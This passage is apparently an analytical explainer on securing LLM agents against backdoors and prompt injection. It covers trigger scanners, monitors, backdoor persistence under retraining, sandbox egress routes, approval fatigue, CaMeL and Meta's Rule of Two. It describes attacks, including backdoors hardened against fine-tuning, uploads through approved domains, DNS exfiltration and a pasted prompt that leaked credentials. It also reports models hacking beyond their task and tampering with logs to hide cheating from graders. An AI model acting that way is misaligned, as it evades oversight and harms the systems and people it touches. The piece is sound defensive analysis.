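Here $x$ is the candidate, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt, and it is unusually low for a real trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's next tokens become very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when its normal answer becomes improbable. A candidate with a low total is therefore likely to be a trigger.

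Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase (88%). It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code, although in one of the five the trigger looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

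Partial triggers often work, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train this weakness away. Souly and colleagues measured high near-trigger accuracy, which shows that some backdoors already lack this weakness.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger as text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Tanveer ran a smaller version of the probe on a model whose weights had been edited directly, so it had no poisoned training examples to memorise. Neither the trigger nor the planted output appeared in 39 attempts.

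Triggers based on meaning are hard to recover even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case, trying to find the condition that activates the backdoor, such as a certain year. Their methods, which use the model's internal activity, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The final step of Microsoft's scanner needs a way to recognise the change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A company worried about agents would need a third, for unrequested tool calls, and the published detection rates don't show how well that would work.

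### Detecting a backdoor as it activates

If nobody finds the trigger beforehand, a monitor might still notice when the model starts to behave differently. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built one that looks only at the model's answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $e$, and compares this with the average for known safe answers, $c$:

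$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

A large $d$ means the answer has drifted from the usual subject matter. The monitor also inserts simple questions with known answers, such as what a country's capital is, and raises an alarm if the replies look unusual. Together, the two checks reportedly caught 85% of real cases with no false alarms.

That figure describes individual answers from one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers collected 40 answers to five prompts, half with the trigger, and the monitor caught 17 of the 20 triggered ones. The paper's breakdown appears to swap the two groups, since it lists 20 detections and three misses among only 20 triggered answers. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds to maximise performance and don't describe a separate set of answers for testing them.

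The task was also easy because every triggered answer contained the same hostile phrase, so an ordinary text search would have caught all 20. Insecure code or a slightly wrong fact would stay much closer to the subject of a normal answer. An unrequested tool call might not change the visible answer, which is why the monitor in *SilentCall* inspected the calls themselves.

Monitors that read the model's internal activity have done better in controlled tests. Matsuoka describes simple classifiers that distinguished triggered from untriggered behaviour almost perfectly in models built to imitate those in *Sleeper Agents*, even though the classifiers' training examples didn't contain the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a classifier could train a backdoor to evade it. Outsiders also can't install these classifiers on a hosted model whose internals the provider keeps private.

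### What a flagged model probably is

Suppose a company screens downloads with a scanner that catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. All three numbers are illustrative. The 85% borrows Zanbaghi and colleagues' figure, though theirs counts answers and this one counts models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
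|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,084 | 98,916 | 100,000 |

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.85}{0.001 \times 0.85 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 7.8\%$$

So about 92% of the flagged models are clean, because real cases are rare. Most alarms from the tool-call monitor in *SilentCall* are false for the same reason.

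The share of flagged models that have backdoors depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which researchers know least about. At a rate of 0.1%, the share would be 46%. At 20%, it would be 0.4%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on too few clean models (13) to firmly rule out a rate that high. The share also depends on how common backdoors are among the scanned files. If the company scans only files from unknown publishers and one in 20 of those has a backdoor, 82% of flags at the original error rates would be correct.

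A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share from 7.8% to 88% among models that both flagged, provided the two made mistakes independently. Independent mistakes are unlikely if both scanners react to unusual weights, because an odd but harmless fine-tune would set off both. Recovering a working trigger is much stronger confirmation, since the investigator can then reproduce the bad behaviour. It still doesn't prove intent, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning faulty shortcuts from their training data. Attackers can exploit these as well.

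In the example, a pass reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,600, but only if the backdoors in circulation resemble those used to measure the scanner's recall.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

A company that suspects a model has a backdoor could try to remove it with further training. *Sleeper Agents* made this look unpromising, but more recent experiments with agents have had mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a credential-stealing backdoor in three coding models. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on successful examples of coding work and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

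| Model | Attack success at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 triggered cases, so the differences of a point or two between the middle columns could easily be due to chance. A remaining rate of 7% is still dangerous if the agent meets the trigger often, because the chance of at least one theft over 50 independent encounters would be 97%.

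The last column shows what happens when the attacker prepares for the developer's training. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the backdoor examples, $g_b$ its gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest), and $g_c$ the corresponding gradient for the clean examples. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the backdoor loss is approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

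If the gradients of the clean-training loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. An attacker can start with a lower backdoor loss, adjust the weights so that the gradients conflict less, or both. Zhan and colleagues did both without access to the developer's data. This raised the attack success rate, measured after all the training, from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

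A developer who compared the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model's coding score with the original's would have noticed something wrong. The original solved 33.7% of a set of standard coding tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7% on release. The two smaller originals solved none of the tasks, so the same comparison would not have revealed a problem with their backdoored versions.

The evidence for removal is stronger when the training targets backdoors in general. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second, known backdoor to an infected model and then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other experiments, the original trigger survived but set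 off the newly planted action, so a defender who tries this should plant a harmless action.

Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of the backdoors that survived. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were harder to erase. Adding a known one removed only about 36% of them, but the follow-up training still cleared 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method on backdoors strengthened in advance, like those of Zhan and colleagues, so it is unclear how well it would work against a prepared attacker.

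A model can stop acting on a trigger but still recognise it. Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour. Cutting out the weights where a trigger is visible may not stop the attack. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Matsuoka reports that disturbing a model's internal activity during training improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. However, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

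In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could use it to check whether the backdoor was gone. A company that doesn't know the trigger may see normal behaviour before and after retraining, whether or not the retraining removed the backdoor. If the company has a trusted model that can do the same job, switching to it is safer than trying to repair the suspect model.

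## Controls on tools, secrets and network access

A company can rarely be certain that a model is clean, but it can limit what any model can do. Ordinary software in the scaffolding, the operating system and the network enforces these limits, so they work regardless of what the weights contain. OpenAI's security guidance for businesses that deploy agents states that authorization and policy controls must stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

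Instructions in a prompt don't restrict what an agent can access. A system prompt that says "you have no internet access" makes the model less likely to try to use the network, but it doesn't block access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* classes system prompts as measures that influence what an agent tends to do, not what it can do.

Prompts can greatly change those tendencies. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes preliminary experiments comparing Codex's normal scaffolding and system prompt with the plainer prompts OpenAI uses in research. The Codex set-up could cut the rate at which a model broke into systems outside its task to under 1% of the original rate. But a prompt forbidding unrequested commands did not stop JFrog's backdoored model.

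### Fewer and narrower tools

Removing a tool stops every attack that needs it but also loses the useful work the tool did, so companies more often narrow a tool than remove it. For example, a company can let an email assistant draft replies but not send them. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder with permission to read only, to read and write, or to read and write but not delete.

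The operating system should enforce these limits, because checking only the text of a command can't reveal everything the command will start. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that blocks changes to files outside the current folder and sends all internet traffic through a proxy, a program that relays or refuses each connection. The restrictions also cover any script or program that the agent's command launches.

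A sandbox may still not cover every tool. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, but add-on tools that users install locally through MCP run outside it. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit inside and some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. A company therefore has to evaluate each of these tools like any other software it installs.

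The limits also have to be in place before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a hook, and Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

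### Who approves a risky call

Scaffolding can stop and ask for approval before actions that are too dangerous to allow automatically but useful enough to keep available, such as making a payment or changing a live database. Claude Code originally asked before every command, file change and network request, and users approved 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

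Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each tool call, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

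Adding human approval after the automated check would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better, but they would have to catch several times as many commands as the testers did to match the classifier. Anthropic sells this product, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

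The classifier also makes mistakes, particularly when someone is looking for its weak points. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People may pay more attention when the scaffolding requests approval less often and for larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that users were reading the plans.

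False alarms also use up attention. The tool-call monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. For an agent, or a team of agents, that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day, this means

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0173 = 173$$

false alarms a day. At two minutes each, one person would spend nearly six hours a day clearing them. A different judging model cut the rate to 0.67%, or 67 alarms, but made the average delay per call almost four times as long.

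A sandbox can reduce this workload, because calls that can't do harm outside it need no approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. If the same share of the 10,000 calls needed no review, 1,600 would remain, with about 28 false alarms. The number of false alarms would probably be higher, since the remaining calls would be the ones that look most like attacks.

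### The least-noticed way out

The safest general rule for network access is to block all outbound connections except those to approved destinations. This stops uploads to unapproved servers, whether started by a backdoor, a planted instruction or a hostile plugin, as long as the program making the connection runs inside the sandbox.

The rule takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Strict rules also block legitimate work. *Tether* (2026) tests a monitor that watches a coding agent's requests to the operating system and enforces fixed rules about files and network hosts. Some of its 74 false alarms came from ordinary connections to hosts the task description hadn't listed. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along with everything else.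 The monitor could detect that a file had been opened but not whether the agent used its contents.

Data can also leak through an approved destination. Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the uploads because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and now treats each approved domain as a "capability grant". For example, approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries may also allow it to publish files there.

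Name resolution is easier to overlook. Before a program can connect to a website, it asks a resolver for the site's numerical address. Many sandboxes permit these lookups even when they block everything else. Haryati and Zychlinski reported in October 2026 that data left a sandbox that permitted only name lookups, and that an allowlisting resolver, which answers only for approved names, stopped the leak. A sandbox may not need a resolver. When Pluto Security examined Anthropic's hosted agent service, it found that the sandbox had no resolver configured and that all outbound traffic had to go through a proxy outside it.

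The July 2026 incident involved a different route. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards turned off, when the models reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI reports that the sandbox had no direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which could connect to the internet. OpenAI has since limited outbound traffic to approved destinations, put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work and hardened the supporting services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced credentials, stricter admission controls and faster alerts.

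OpenAI (2026) said its first restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity". In the incident, the models were trying to complete their assigned task, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded them for working around limits. There was no planted backdoor and no outside attacker. A scan for deliberate backdoors would therefore have missed the problem, but a closed network route would have stopped the models whatever the cause of their behavior.

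Data needs only one open route to leave. Suppose a company has identified ten possible routes, including software mirrors, name lookups, approved websites, shared storage and telemetry, and is 95% sure that it has closed each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are closed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

This leaves a 40% chance that at least one listed route is open, not counting any routes missing from the list. Testing from inside the sandbox is better evidence than a network diagram because it may reveal a connection the diagram omits.

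### Secrets the agent never holds

An agent can't leak a password it can't reach, so Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine. The agent instead gets a token that works for one session, has fewer permissions than the user and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

A February 2026 test at Anthropic shows why these controls matter even with a well-trained model. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions but included a request to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, checks on whether an action matches the user's wishes did not flag it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic work in this situation.

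Short-lived credentials help most when someone finds them long after they leaked. In the July incident, the models used Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the public internet, which would have been useless if they had expired. Expiry helps less when a thief uses a token within seconds. In that case, the damage depends on what the token permits, so a token that can only read one project is much safer than one that can change every project.

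A proxy outside the sandbox can attach a service's credential to approved requests, so the agent can use the service without seeing it. This prevents the credential from being stolen, but the agent can still misuse the service, for example by deleting the wrong records if the proxy allows it to delete records.

### What a bandwidth cap protects

A company that hosts a valuable model also has to protect the weights from theft, and their size helps. Take a model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the file contains

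$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times \frac{4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ TB}$$

If the company limits outbound traffic to 1 MB per second, copying the file takes 1.4 million seconds, or about 16 days. The defenders have that long to notice a steady stream of data and cut it off.

The same cap does not protect a password, because 20 characters take only about 20 microseconds to send. If the company tightened the cap a hundredfold, to 10 kilobytes per second, the weights would take more than four years to send, but the password would still take only two milliseconds. A customer database of a million 200-byte records falls in between, taking just over three minutes at the original cap and about five and a half hours at the tighter one.

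The cap has to apply to the company's total outbound traffic. If 16 servers are each allowed 1 MB per second, an attacker who controls them all can copy the weights in about a day.

### Logs that someone reads

The 16 days help only if somebody notices the traffic. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, an early warning of the trouble that led to the July incident. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and published an account of it.

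An alert therefore needs a recipient who understands it and has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

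When a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the theft looks normal in the log because the request was authorised and succeeded. Logs are more useful if they also record which files the agent had read, which account received the data and how much was sent. A company can also plant a fake credential that no legitimate task would use, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an attack.

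Logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. OpenAI found that some of its models tried to tamper with their message records to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the copies that its graders and monitors read.

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Cowork's virtual machine keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but it also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards and acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

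### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

The controls so far limit what an agent can do after something has gone wrong. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, aims to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named colleague:

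1. A privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the result to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before the message goes out, the software checks the call against the company's security policies.

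If the notes contain a planted instruction, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it can't add another email to the program. The notes can still influence which branch runs when the program contains a condition, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, create a reminder".

The policies in step 4 protect the data inside a permitted action. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Write $R(v)$ for the permitted readers of a value $v$. A natural rule for a value $v$ made from $a$ and $b$ is that only people who may read both can read the result:

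$$R(v) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

The policy then allows the agent to send $v$ only to people in $R(v)$. If all staff may read the meeting notes but only the personnel department may read a salary file, the agent can send a summary of both only to the personnel department. Applying the rule doesn't require judging whether the text looks malicious.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Performance fell more when Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. One reason for the drop is that the privileged model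 must write its program before seeing what the tools return.

On a separate set of 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates had been 36.1% and 24.6%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so the tests measured only a drawback to using CaMeL with that model.

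However, a perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept rewriting based on what had worked. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Most of the defences were insecure or made the agent much less useful. Some designs that restrict the agent's actions, as CaMeL does, held up better.

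The attacks that still got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, a coordinating agent passes a summary of job applicants to a messaging agent. The summary contains a planted instruction, and the messaging agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Each agent follows its own rules, but the applicants' details still go to an outsider. The researchers prevent this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped every attack in the test but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

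CaMeL offers less protection against a backdoor. The design relies on the privileged model to write a safe program, but a backdoored model could write a harmful one in response to the user's topic, the date or a tool description. Only the policy check could then block it. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off to measure the effect of the separation alone, so their 0.2% result doesn't measure protection against a backdoor. A company that doesn't trust its model's weights needs to write the policies as well as install CaMeL.

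### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a new agent architecture, while Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb that a developer can apply to an existing one. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

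An email assistant that can read untrusted messages, access private mail and send email can read a malicious message, search the inbox and send what it finds to the attacker. The developer can remove the untrusted input by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove its access to private mail by running it in a test environment with no real mail. The developer can also restrict sending to known recipients or have a person check each draft.

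Each choice limits what the agent can do. In Meta's examples, a web research assistant has to work without the user's logged-in accounts. A travel assistant needs confirmation before every booking and can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because an address can contain private data. Meta admits that some popular uses, such as agents that work unattended in the background, are hard to fit into the rule.

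Under the rule, a task that needs all three properties also needs human approval or another reliable check. Anthropic's experiment suggests that human approval is the weakest part of the scheme, at least when the agent asks often. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers.

The rule addresses dangers that arrive in the input, but a backdoor is already in the weights. Meta's third example is an internal coding agent with access to live systems and permission to change them. It satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted material, but a model like JFrog's could still steal secrets in this configuration. A company that can't vouch for its weights should treat A as always present and allow only one of the other two properties.

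Vague requests are a problem for both designs. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action, for example by asking an agent to do whatever an email says. CaMeL can't write a full program for that request before reading the email. The user could instead ask the agent to list the actions the email requests, and then choose which ones the agent should take.

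### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company downloads a model, can't rule out that it has a backdoor, and uses it in three ways. A summariser condenses internal reports on a computer with no network connection. A chat assistant reads web pages and displays links to the user. A coding agent has a shell and credentials for the company's code and cloud services.

| Deployment | Possible threat | Control | What remains |
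|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | False or slanted summaries | Readers check important claims against the original | Errors in summaries that nobody checks |
| Offline summariser | Code in the package runs at loading | Safetensors, no custom code, a separate machine | Flaws in the serving software |
| Offline summariser | Theft of the reports | No network connection | Files that people copy to other machines |
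| Chat assistant | False answers caused by the weights or a web page | Visible sources, checks on important claims | Bad text that the user believes |
| Chat assistant | Private data leaves inside a web address | The assistant opens and displays only addresses that a trusted source returned | Leaks through approved sites |
| Chat assistant | Links to fraudulent sites | Checks on each link's destination | New fraudulent sites that the checks miss |
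| Coding agent | Theft of credentials or code | Narrow, short-lived tokens, egress denied by default, an allowlisting resolver | Leaks through approved services |
| Coding agent | Deleted or damaged files | Write access to one folder, backups, approval for changes to live systems | Work done since the last backup, and harmful changes that someone approves |
| Coding agent | Commands from a hostile plugin or hook | Fixed plugin versions, a sandbox that also covers hooks | Harm inside the sandbox |
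| Coding agent | Insecure code | Review and security tests before release | Flaws that reviewers and tests miss |

A backdoor trained to upload files would achieve nothing in the summariser. The main danger there is a plausible-looking error. If a summary leaves out the only paragraph in a safety report that mentions a cracked part, nothing in the system will flag the omission.

If the chat assistant starts each session empty, the only private data it can leak is what the user has typed. If the company adds a memory of past conversations, a web page that could previously only mislead the user might also extract personal details. Turning memory off while the assistant browses removes that risk but makes its answers less personal. Asking the user for approval is a poor substitute, because few people can tell from a long web address whether it contains their data.

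The coding agent has all three of Meta's properties, and it is the only one of the three deployments where JFrog's backdoor would have both the tool and the secrets it needs. The company could split the work between two agents, giving only web access to one and only the credentials to the other. The browsing agent's findings would still be untrusted, so it should pass them on in a narrow form, such as a version number that ordinary software can check, rather than as free text that the other agent might obey.

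Dividing the work would not make the code itself safer. A login page with a serious flaw still leaves the sandbox the way code is meant to, when a developer accepts the change and publishes it.
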